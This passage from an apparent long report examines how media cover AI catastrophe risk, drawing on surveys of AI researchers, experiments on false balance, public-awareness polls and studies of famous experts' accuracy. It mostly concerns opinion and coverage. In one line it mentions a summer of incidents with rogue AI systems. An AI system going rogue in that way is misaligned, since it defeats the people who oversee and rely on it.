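| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find work | 38% | 27% | 36% |

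Some participants saw only the table. Others also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. The comments made participants think the economists agreed less about the carbon tax and taxi fares, even though the table was on the same screen, and made them less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on wages and the minimum wage, where the economists were divided.

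Koehler had found something similar in three experiments with film reviews, though the effects were modest. The largest effect came when participants had to rate each excerpt, which ensured they read it. In that experiment, people who had seen the best and the worst review of each of ten films also thought afterwards that critics generally disagreed. None of these studies concerned AI, and few people have strong feelings about taxi fares. Someone who already has a firm opinion may find it easier to dismiss the expert on the other side.

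The results suggest that pairing two opposing experts misleads audiences mainly when most of the field agrees. Whether a debate about AI catastrophe is misleading therefore depends mainly on whether AI researchers are divided, as economists are on the minimum wage, or nearly united, as economists are on the carbon tax.

### What do AI researchers think?

Boykoff and Boykoff could compare the newspapers with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments. For AI catastrophe, the nearest thing to a measure of expert opinion is a handful of surveys, which at first seem to conflict.

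*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey for which the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues. The results appeared in a journal two years later. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, describes a University College London (UCL) survey of researchers in more than 90 countries. Field (2025) looked for the causes of the disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

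| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 researchers, 15% of those invited | The probability of human extinction or a similar outcome | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| UCL, described by Karanam | Over 4,000 researchers | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk |
| Field | 111 experts | What explains their differing views of the risk | Many knew little about core ideas in AI safety |

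Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent, and 47 per cent of people gave about 10 per cent or more. The second asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was like the first but set a limit of 100 years, and its median was also 5 per cent.

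The median for the second question was 10 per cent, which is odd because any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is also one caused by advances in AI, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to contradict themselves, but the answers show that people aren't firmly committed to these numbers. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from other research, in which college graduates estimated the risk as almost a million times lower when the question came with examples of unlikely events.

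Respondents to UCL's survey answered in their own words, and Karanam and her colleagues sorted the answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse with 9.9 and misinformation with 8.8, while existential risk came sixteenth. Karanam concludes that extinction is not what worries AI researchers and calls the results a corrective to media hype.

The two surveys are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Another person might give extinction only a 1 per cent chance and worry about it most because so much is at stake. An open question about worries shows what is on people's minds, while a probability question shows how likely they think something is once a researcher has raised it.

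The AI Impacts survey supports this explanation. Some of its respondents rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. These respondents came from the same group that gave a median chance of 5 or 10 per cent for extinction or something like it, and they ranked their concerns much as UCL's respondents did.

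UCL's 3.4 per cent is also a narrow count. It excludes the 4.0 per cent of answers about alignment and control and the 1.0 per cent about people losing power to AI. The percentages in Karanam's table add up to about 137, so some answers must have had more than one label, and the three groups together make up at most 8.4 per cent. That share is still small, which shows that few researchers think of catastrophe first when asked what worries them, but not that the rest are unconcerned.

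### How far to trust the surveys

Critics distrust the AI Impacts survey partly because of the people associated with it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links AI risk to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to human existence. The survey's funders included Open Philanthropy, which also pays for work on preventing AI catastrophe. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results would exaggerate the field's concern.

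AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a fairly convincing reply to the concern about selection bias. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so that figure can't have come from enthusiasts for the subject. But 85 per cent of the people invited did not answer, and nobody knows what they think. According to AI Impacts, UCL's response rate was only 4 per cent.

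AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the 5 per cent refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments, so a headline that mentions only extinction may make the result sound more frightening than the answers were.

A larger problem is that these may not be the right experts. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and Field found that people highly skilled in machine learning may have met few of the ideas they need to assess the danger. One could give more weight to people who have studied the danger. In the AI Impacts survey, those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. But they may have thought about the risks because they were already worried, in which case a survey of specialists would have its own bias.

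The answers are also three years old. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI has already solved such problems. This doesn't necessarily mean researchers are more frightened now. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, they moved the date by which AI would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task from 2060 to 2047, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent.

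A survey of researchers is still much better than the impression an editor might get from people who follow the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average. AI researchers averaged 16.2 per cent on a similar question. The wording differed slightly, but the gap is probably mainly due to people who worry about AI being more likely to attend an event about it.

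### One guest at 99 per cent, one at zero

A producer could easily find the two guests described at the start. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of p(doom) ranging from 99.9 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to less than 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun).

The AI Impacts survey roughly shows how many researchers each guest would speak for. Besides the three questions about extinction, it asked everybody to assume that AI will one day outdo people at every task, and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". Sixty-four per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, so at most 36 per cent agreed with the guest who puts the risk at zero.

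The published results don't say how many people were near 99 per cent, but they set a limit. On average, respondents gave the extremely bad outcome 9 per cent. We also know that 38 per cent of them gave it at least 10 per cent, and that another 20 per cent gave it between 5 and 10. Let q be the share who gave it 99 per cent or more, and suppose everyone else chose the lowest number their group allows. Then

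0.99q + 0.10 × (0.38 − q) + 0.05 × 0.20 ≤ 0.09

0.89q ≤ 0.042

q ≤ 0.047

At most about 5 per cent of researchers could have been nearly certain of disaster, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 9 per cent. The first of the three extinction questions had a higher average, 16.2 per cent, so by the same method the limit is about 13 per cent. In both cases the true share is probably much lower.

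On the question that everyone answered, the two guests represent at most 41 per cent of researchers, leaving at least 59 per cent unrepresented. A viewer who averages the guests' estimates gets 49.5 per cent, about ten times the median. Another viewer may decide that the experts know nothing because they contradict each other so flatly.

With five guests, a producer could match the survey almost exactly. Forty-two per cent of respondents put the chance of the extremely bad outcome below 5 per cent, 20 per cent put it between 5 and 10, and 38 per cent put it at 10 or more. The panel would have two guests from the first group, one from the second and two from the third. Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, could take one of the last two places. A guest whose estimate is 99 per cent would belong on such a panel only occasionally.

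Broadcasters can still invite Yampolskiy or LeCun. An argument can be right even if hardly anyone accepts it, and a host like Dwarkesh Patel can spend hours testing one. A two-guest debate misleads the audience when the presenter introduces the guests as if each represented half of expert opinion.

### Does coverage inflate a minority's alarm?

Critics of the extinction stories often say that reporters have turned the fears of a few people into the main story about AI. The surveys support this claim about people who are nearly certain of doom, but not about people who think the danger is real, since 58 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

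The critics can also cite a less famous result from the same survey. When asked how much people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 44 per cent of researchers said "to a large extent" and another 11 per cent said "almost entirely". A researcher can believe this and still worry, for example if they think the public fears robots with guns when it should fear software with badly chosen goals. But a reporter who cites the 5 per cent median as proof that researchers share the public's fears leaves out this important result.

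*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the AI harms that news outlets in six countries reported between January 2022 and October 2024. Among American articles that described some harm from AI, 37.3 per cent mentioned social, economic or environmental damage, 31.1 per cent mentioned malicious use, and 20.0 per cent mentioned failures and safety problems of AI systems themselves. The last category includes loss of human control but also ordinary faults, such as guardrails that are easy to break, so warnings of AI escaping control probably appeared in well under a fifth of these articles.

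The average doesn't reflect how coverage varied with outlets' politics. When right-leaning American outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they tended to focus on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones focused on systems that don't work well. Allaham and colleagues could collect only articles that were free to read, which excludes much of the most influential press. They also counted articles, although one front-page interview with Hinton may reach more people than 50 short items about chatbots. The figures are evidence against the idea that extinction dominated the news, but they don't measure how much alarm readers felt.

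Studies of tone don't settle whether coverage is balanced either. Piper and Pearman estimate that North American articles about AI were more than twice as likely to be negative as those from China, India or the Middle East. The North American articles were most negative about politics and more positive about healthcare and finance. But a negative article about faked election videos may represent every relevant expert fairly, and a positive one may rely on a single enthusiast. An accurate story about the 5 per cent median would probably, and rightly, count as negative.

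### Does it make a serious concern look fringe?

People who worry about AI catastrophe have the opposite complaint, that journalists treat them as eccentrics. A reporter who does so is wrong about the field. The AI Impacts survey summarised an argument by Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Forty-one per cent of researchers called this a very important problem, and 13 per cent put it among the most important in the field. Seventy per cent thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

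Researchers seem to see Russell's problem as serious, but as one of many in AI. They generally did not think that working on it today was more valuable than working on the field's other problems.

It is harder to show that journalists play down the concern. There are examples, such as the laughter in the White House briefing room in 2023 and the New York Times's habit of casting people from outside the industry as contrarians. But British newspapers mostly reported that year's extinction statement with respect. The concern got very little coverage before ChatGPT, which could have made it seem marginal, but since then this complaint has looked weaker than the first. Careless reporting of UCL's survey could strengthen the complaint, because "only 3 per cent of researchers worry about extinction" would make a good but misleading headline.

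### Who is missing when there are two sides?

A format with two sides assumes that each expert belongs to one of them. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, which would make them the optimists in a debate. Yet 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome:

0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33

About a third of respondents expected AI to turn out well on balance and also saw a real chance of disaster. A producer could book any of them for either side without misrepresenting their views. More likely, the producer will book none of them, because a guest who partly agrees with both sides makes for a slow debate.

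The format also leaves out people mainly concerned with the harm AI does now, or wrongly casts them as opponents of people worried about extinction. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe a caricature of the debate in which "Ethics" researchers care about bias and inequality and "Alignment" researchers care about extinction. They think the two groups differ over how likely AI is to get out of control, but they find a lot of common ground. Both groups tend to think that technology companies don't take responsibility seriously, that competition makes companies careless and that governments should regulate them.

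A debate between the two groups hides this agreement. If a producer invites a researcher on biased software as the "skeptic", that person will spend the programme arguing that AI won't kill everyone, and viewers will learn little about cases like that of the pregnant woman police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system picked her out. Asking both guests how governments should supervise AI companies would probably produce a better discussion. They might agree on independent testing but disagree about what to test for.

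Bristow and colleagues list other questions that divide people, such as whether AI will soon be able to do most useful work and whether it is safe to publish powerful models for anyone to use. A person's answer to one doesn't reliably predict their answer to another. The complaint about the two-sided format has the best support of the three.

### Saying where the weight of opinion lies

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken described a general conflict between two reporting norms in *How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting* (2020). Reporters feel bound to present opposing hypotheses without favouring either, but also to favour the more reliable one, and they can't do both when one hypothesis has much better support. Gerken proposed redefining balance so that reporters present each hypothesis in a way that reflects the strength and kind of its justification.

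This rules out equal treatment of the two sides on climate change, but on AI catastrophe it requires more than counting experts, because a survey shows how many researchers hold a belief but not what supports it. A reporter who followed Gerken would explain that the case for danger rests on general arguments about goals and control and on tests of present systems, while the case against it rests on doubts about whether those arguments apply to the AI that companies will build. Neither side has a record of past catastrophes. A viewer who knows this will understand why a confident 99 per cent and a confident zero are both hard to justify.

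Judging the strength of a justification is difficult for reporters, who quote both sides because they lack time and expertise. Many newsrooms therefore use a simpler rule. The communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody proposed in 2005 that reporters describe the competing views but also find out and report where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. Koehler quotes similar guidance from the BBC's governing body and from the American broadcaster NPR.

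Experiments suggest the rule helps. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes research in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the expert consensus. Koehler reviews other studies with similar results, including one on the discredited link between vaccines and autism. In that study, numbers had more effect on people's beliefs when they appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists.

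Koehler found that two opposing comments still misled people who had the exact percentages, so providing the percentages isn't a complete cure. But he gave everyone the percentages, so his experiments can't show how much worse people would have done without them.

All this evidence comes from subjects on which most experts agree, where the aim is to stop a few dissenters from looking like half the field. On AI catastrophe, viewers need to learn that opinions vary widely, with many researchers giving it a low but worrying probability and few thinking it nearly certain. A researcher could test whether survey results help viewers learn this by showing people a two-guest debate, with or without the results, and asking them to guess how AI researchers' answers are distributed.

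### What an editor can do without a consensus

An editor can start by splitting the subject into smaller questions, because experts agree on some of them. Hardly any AI researcher says that catastrophe is certain, most give it some chance, and a large majority want more work on safety. A programme can report these as facts about the field and save the debate for what is in dispute, such as whether the chance is closer to 1 per cent or 20 per cent. What governments should do is a separate discussion, and the producer needs people who know about law, economics and international agreements to take part in it.

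The presenter can ask every guest the same question, specifying the outcome, the date and any conditions. It also helps to invite someone whose estimate is near the median. The discussion can still be interesting, because a researcher who gives human extinction a 5 per cent chance will be challenged from both sides. One opponent will ask how she can keep working in the field, and the other will ask where she got the number, while guests at either extreme would not have to answer both questions.

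The order of speakers may also matter. In Koehler's experiment on economics, people were more willing to say that there was enough agreement to guide policy if they read the economist who agreed before the one who disagreed. This is weak evidence, because the order had no clear effect on how much agreement they saw among the experts, but programmes could easily alternate who goes first.

Most news reports are too short for five guests or an explanation of survey methods, but they can fit a sentence or two on what researchers think, for example: "Most AI researchers in a 2023 survey expected advanced AI to do more good than harm. But the typical researcher also saw a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction." A presenter could read this out before a debate so that viewers know the two guests don't represent the full range of expert views.

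## Do audiences treat the people they see and hear as experts?

Visibility makes someone an expert by reputation only if other people defer to them, which means believing a claim partly because of who makes it. But viewers may watch a guest for an hour without being persuaded, or remember a warning and forget who gave it.

In *Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power*, Archer, Cawston and colleagues (2020) say that people have more epistemic power the more they can influence what others think, believe and know, and the more they can help others gain such influence or stop them from having it. For example, when a teacher praises a pupil's mathematics, classmates become more likely to believe the pupil's answers. The paper is about actors and singers in politics, but it helps to separate three effects of fame that also matter for AI experts: being heard, being believed, and deciding which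 questions people discuss.

Someone can be heard without being believed. Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, drew attention to his anti-technology manifesto by threatening to keep bombing until a major newspaper published it. Archer and colleagues doubt that this made him more credible to many people, but it did put his ideas in front of readers already inclined to like them.

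### How many people know the names?

In April 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 2,000 US adults for their opinion of several technology executives. It published the results in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and two companion reports, *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026) and *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026):

| Executive | Not familiar | Neutral | Favourable | Unfavourable |
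|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 31% | 24% | 18% | 28% |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 45% | 25% | 18% | 12% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 50% | 24% | 12% | 13% |

Altman has been on all four TIME lists, yet fewer than half of Americans have an opinion of him. Even that share may be too high, because some people tell pollsters they know a name when they don't. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* describes an extreme case, in which 19 per cent of 6,130 Americans said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6 per cent seemed to have done so after the strictest checks.

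There seems to be no comparable poll on Hinton or Yudkowsky, but neither is likely to be better known than Altman. A Nobel Prize doesn't make a scientist a household name. Research!America's *Can you name a living scientist* (2026) reports a January poll in which Roger Penrose, who won the physics prize in 2020, was named by 2 per cent. Mentions of Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist and popular broadcaster, had risen by 13 points in a year.

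Many people who hear Hinton's warning therefore don't know who he is, and learn why he is worth listening to only from the presenter's introduction.

### Whom do people say they trust?

Polls on trust usually ask about types of people, which makes sense when few respondents know the names. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. In its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 69 per cent said they would most trust AI researchers at universities or non-profit organisations, or international bodies, for guidance on AI safety. That figure combines several answers, so no single group had that much support. Far fewer chose AI companies or their leaders.

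In the full results of Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), one in five respondents trusted nobody. The share was 30 per cent among those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, though one might have expected them to be the keenest audience for experts who warn about AI.

CARMA, a media-analysis firm, also found that academics were the most trusted sources on AI and chief executives among the least, even though chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in the coverage it studied. Visibility alone does not seem to be enough to create trust.

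The public relations firm Edelman (2025) got a different result. In its poll, 78 per cent of Americans trusted "someone like me" to tell the truth about generative AI, more than trusted experts, chief executives or government leaders. Across the countries polled, "someone like me" was on average about twice as trusted as a chief executive or government leader, according to Fortune (2025). The polls' results differ partly because their questions were different. A friend can say whether a chatbot is useful at work, but few people would ask that friend how to control superintelligence. Podcast hosts might benefit from the preference for familiar people, since regular listeners can feel they know the host.

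US adults also view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) found this in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, using surveys of a national panel from 2023 to 2025, and traced the difference to doubts about AI scientists' prudence. A researcher who accuses the field of recklessness might even benefit from these doubts, because he shares them.

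### What happens when people read or watch a warning?

The Existential Risk Observatory campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to human existence. In December 2022, it began testing how real articles and videos affect people. In its study *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, 500 American and Dutch participants each saw one of ten items, with 50 people per item. Before and after seeing their item, they ranked events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction in that time.

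The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Depending on the item, between 26 and 64 per cent of participants either mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before. Videos had more effect than articles. A CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking seemed to do especially well. One reader of the results suggested this was because of Hawking's reputation as a genius, and another suggested it was because of the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who also spoke in the clip. It's impossible to tell from the survey which explanation is right, because everyone in that group saw both men.

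In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran a second study with 350 Americans and seven items, and this time it also asked whether participants trusted the outlet:

| Item | Participants who trusted the outlet | Average rise in estimated chance of extinction | Average rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, by Yudkowsky | Over 80% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNBC | Over 80% | 9 points | 1.3 |
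| CNN | Over 80% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| The Economist | Over 80% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| Fox News video | 62% | About 8 points | 0.7 |
| TIME, by Barten and Yampolskiy | Over 80% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | 55% | About 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory concluded that warnings have more effect when they come from trusted outlets. The concern ratings support this, since both Fox items came last, but the estimates of extinction risk support it much less. One TIME article produced the largest rise in those estimates and another produced one of the smallest, and the Fox video raised them about as much as The Economist did.

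With only 50 people per item, some of these differences could be due to chance. The participants came from Prolific, an online survey service. A commenter on the first study warned that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and well educated. Fox might do better with its own viewers.

Both studies only compare the same people's answers before and after. Someone who estimates the risk of extinction, watches an alarming video and then answers the same question again can guess what the researchers hope to find. Thinking about extinction may also change the answer, whatever the video contains. A control group that watched something unrelated would help measure this. If its average estimate had risen by 2 points, for example, only 4.8 of the 6.8 points in the first study could be credited to the articles and videos. The Observatory also didn't check how long the changes lasted.

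The survey at the Harvard event in March 2026 had no control group either, and its co-author Nate Soares was the speaker. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares attendees by how much they already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about AI risk, nine raised their estimates of it and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers may have deferred more to the speaker, but his arguments were also newer to them, and the experts may have taken those arguments into account years before.

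*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 9,300 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain. Some read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

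People who read about extinction rated AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The larger increase is 7 per cent of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the third experiment found an increase of 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Warnings therefore seem to have a real but small effect, at least when people read a few headlines once.

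None of these studies measured deference directly, by giving people the same argument from a famous speaker and an unknown one. Most of the evidence on fame is about topics other than AI risk. In 2013 the actor Angelina Jolie wrote in the New York Times about having a mastectomy after a genetic test showed that she was at high risk of breast cancer. Archer and colleagues cite an observational study which found that 64 per cent more American women had the same test in the 15 days after her article.

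In a review of many studies, celebrity endorsements improved consumers' attitudes to products but had no average effect on what they intended to do. In a study of British voters, endorsements had much more influence on people who spent little time thinking about politics. Fame probably also helps some AI experts persuade people, especially those new to the subject, but the AI studies haven't shown this.

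### Deciding what people worry about

Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press may not often tell people what to think, but it is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to ...". Archer and colleagues argue that celebrities also have some of this power to direct attention. For AI, there is stronger evidence that media attention gets people thinking about extinction than that people believe a speaker because of fame.

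The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans, without mentioning AI, to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. In December 2022, 7 per cent included AI, robots or computers. The share rose to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in 2026.

A survey like this, with about 300 participants, has a margin of error of around five points. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto calls the method rough and says some participants contradict themselves. The steady rise is more convincing than any single figure, but coverage may not have caused all of it. The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems contributed to the latest increase.

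Thinking that AI could cause extinction doesn't make it a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 25 per cent of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI. That leaves about 2 per cent who did both:

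2 / 27 ≈ 7%

Voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than voters in general to put it among their top issues. Some may have said "likely" without really believing it, and others may see nothing a politician could do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and the existential risk theme performed worst.

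Hoes and Gilardi also tested the critics' complaint that extinction stories distract people from present harms, and found no consistent evidence that they do. In their first experiment, headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. In the second, these headlines lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and the larger third experiment did not repeat it. Even people who had just read about extinction considered present harms more likely than extinction.

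These experiments measure only what readers think. Newsrooms have limited staff and parliaments have limited time, so attention to extinction could still displace work on biased software even if no one becomes less worried about it.

### Fame among people with power

If most of the public doesn't know the experts by name, the standing they gain from media coverage probably matters most among people who follow AI for their work, such as officials, journalists and research funders. An adviser preparing a hearing, for example, needs a few possible witnesses and will recognise people voters have never heard of.

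*Big bang, low bar* notes that the question of extinction from AI reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is harder to show that any one author's fame brought it there. For instance, the White House responded to questions about Yudkowsky's TIME essay, but that doesn't mean anyone there consulted him.

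It is hard to find a clear case, in which an official names an article, book or podcast as the reason for consulting its author. Ian Hogarth comes close, because he was leading the British government's taskforce on advanced AI within months of his Financial Times essay. But he was also a technology investor, and the timing doesn't show why ministers chose him. The New York City Council probably wouldn't have invited Jacob Coxon without his resignation post, though his jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic gave it another reason to invite him.

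Archer and colleagues describe a similar process in the campaign against sexual harassment. The activist Tarana Burke used the phrase "me too" in 2007, but it drew widespread attention only when celebrities such as Alyssa Milano took it up. They welcome the result but find the process hard to reconcile with the democratic ideal that everyone should have an equal chance to influence debate. Concern about AI catastrophe spread in much the same way. Yudkowsky had worked on the problem since 2001, and governments took it up after Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies warned about it publicly. Officials may have been right to listen, but the basic argument had been available to them much earlier.

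Archer and Cawston (2021), in *Celebrity Politics and Democratic Elitism*, view celebrity influence more favourably under theories of democracy that give elites a larger role, but warn that it carries risks there too.

Critics also struggle to reduce this kind of influence, because publicly challenging a famous person's claim gives it more publicity. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* responded with another article on the subject.

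## Do the most visible commentators know more?

The influence of famous commentators would be less worrying if they were famous because they knew more. In an essay for Project Syndicate, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described two views of whether the best-known experts know more. In the optimistic view, experts compete for the attention of editors and producers, who drop those with poor records. In the pessimistic view, the media care more about popular prejudices than reasoned debate, so the best-known experts may even be the least accurate in the long run. Researchers have tested these views on political forecasters, public intellectuals and climate scientists, but none of the studies described here scores famous AI commentators as a group.

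### Fame and political forecasts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or giving advice on politics and economics. They had made 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes, and Tetlock later compared their answers with what happened.

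The experts did little or no better than well-informed people outside the field, and often did worse than a rule that gave every outcome the same chance. Tetlock then looked for traits that separated good forecasters from bad ones. The blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that education, experience and access to classified information had no statistically significant relation to accuracy. Fame had the strongest relation of any background factor, with better-known experts doing slightly worse. That wasn't significant either, so it doesn't show that the media choose bad forecasters. It does count against the optimistic view, because famous experts should have done clearly better if editors were screening out people with poor records. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who got little public attention.

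How experts thought mattered more than their backgrounds. Tetlock called people who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who draw on many ideas and tolerate uncertainty "foxes". On a scale where the average expert scores zero and higher is better, foxes scored 0.015, random guessing −0.01 and hedgehogs −0.025. The best statistical models scored 0.07. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them.

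Tetlock argues that hedgehogs nevertheless make better television, particularly when a producer pairs two who disagree, whereas a debate between foxes gets lost in nuance. In *Ditch the 'Experts'*, Colvin (2006) quotes Tetlock's suggestion that experts, the media and the public may be locked in a "symbiotic triangle", in which each gets something it wants and nobody has much reason to check the forecasts. This is plausible, but the preference for hedgehogs can't have been overwhelming, or famous experts would have made much worse forecasts than the others.

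Tschoegl and Armstrong also defend the hedgehogs. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, and found his clients wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He describes their approach as consulting four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog, then averaging the six forecasts. In Tetlock's data, the hedgehogs' average was close to the foxes', so consulting both extremes introduced little bias. That doesn't carry over to AI catastrophe, where averaging a guest who puts the risk at 99 per cent with one who puts it at zero gives about 50 per cent, roughly ten times the typical researcher's estimate.

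A forecasting score also doesn't measure everything experts are good for. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that political experts are very good at asking insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options. A safety researcher who discovers a way for training to go wrong may be very useful even if they can't predict whether or when it will happen. The blog post *Tackling Tetlock* raises another objection, that Tetlock chose hard and controversial questions. The experts might have beaten everyone else comfortably on easier ones.

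### Celebrity and scholarship

Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, measured quality by scholarly citations instead of forecasts. For *Public Intellectuals* (2001), he listed 546 public intellectuals and counted their media mentions, web hits and scholarly citations from mid-1995 to mid-2000. Across the whole list, people with more media mentions tended to have more citations. But among the 100 with the most media mentions, those with more mentions tended to have fewer citations, according to Slate's *Does Celebrity Make Intellectuals Stupid?*.

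The same article notes in the intellectuals' defence that 18 of the 100 most mentioned were also among the 100 most cited. But if the two lists had nothing to do with each other, the expected overlap would be

100 × 100 / 546 ≈ 18

So at the top, being on the media list did not predict being on the citation list. This may be partly because Posner's group of 546 includes journalists and politicians, who have few or no scholarly citations.

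Posner's explanation is that media work takes time away from research. Another is that people often get into the news because of their position. An earlier Slate column in the same series notes that the most mentioned intellectuals had often worked in government, and quotes Posner's tongue-in-cheek advice that academics who want fame should try government service rather than publish more. FindLaw's review of the book says Posner's own total includes hundreds of mentions from his part in the Microsoft antitrust case. A count of Sam Altman's appearances would have the same problem, because reporters write about him whenever OpenAI does something.

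Citations have limits too. Slate suggests that academics may look down on colleagues who address large questions for a general audience, and may therefore cite them less. A review from the Hoover Institution questions whether an average means much for a group that includes both the poet Ezra Pound and the economist Martin Feldstein. The same objection would apply to any list of AI commentators that put a philosopher, a chip designer and a podcaster together.

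In a 2002 talk about his book *Public Intellectuals* (2002), Posner argued that academic public intellectuals now entertain people and give them a sense of solidarity, but rarely influence policy. If audiences want those things, they have little reason to punish mistakes. His claim about policy fits AI less well, since warnings from scientists helped put the risk of extinction on governments' agendas.

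### Climate scientists and contrarians

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with the 386 most cited climate scientists. They searched about 100,000 media articles on climate change, nearly all in English, from 2000 to October 2016. They then repeated the comparison for 30 mainstream outlets, and for the 224 contrarians who had published at least one paper in their collection of climate research, whom they matched with the 224 most cited scientists:

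| People compared | Outlets | Articles featuring contrarians | Articles featuring scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 in each group | All | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 386 in each group | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 |
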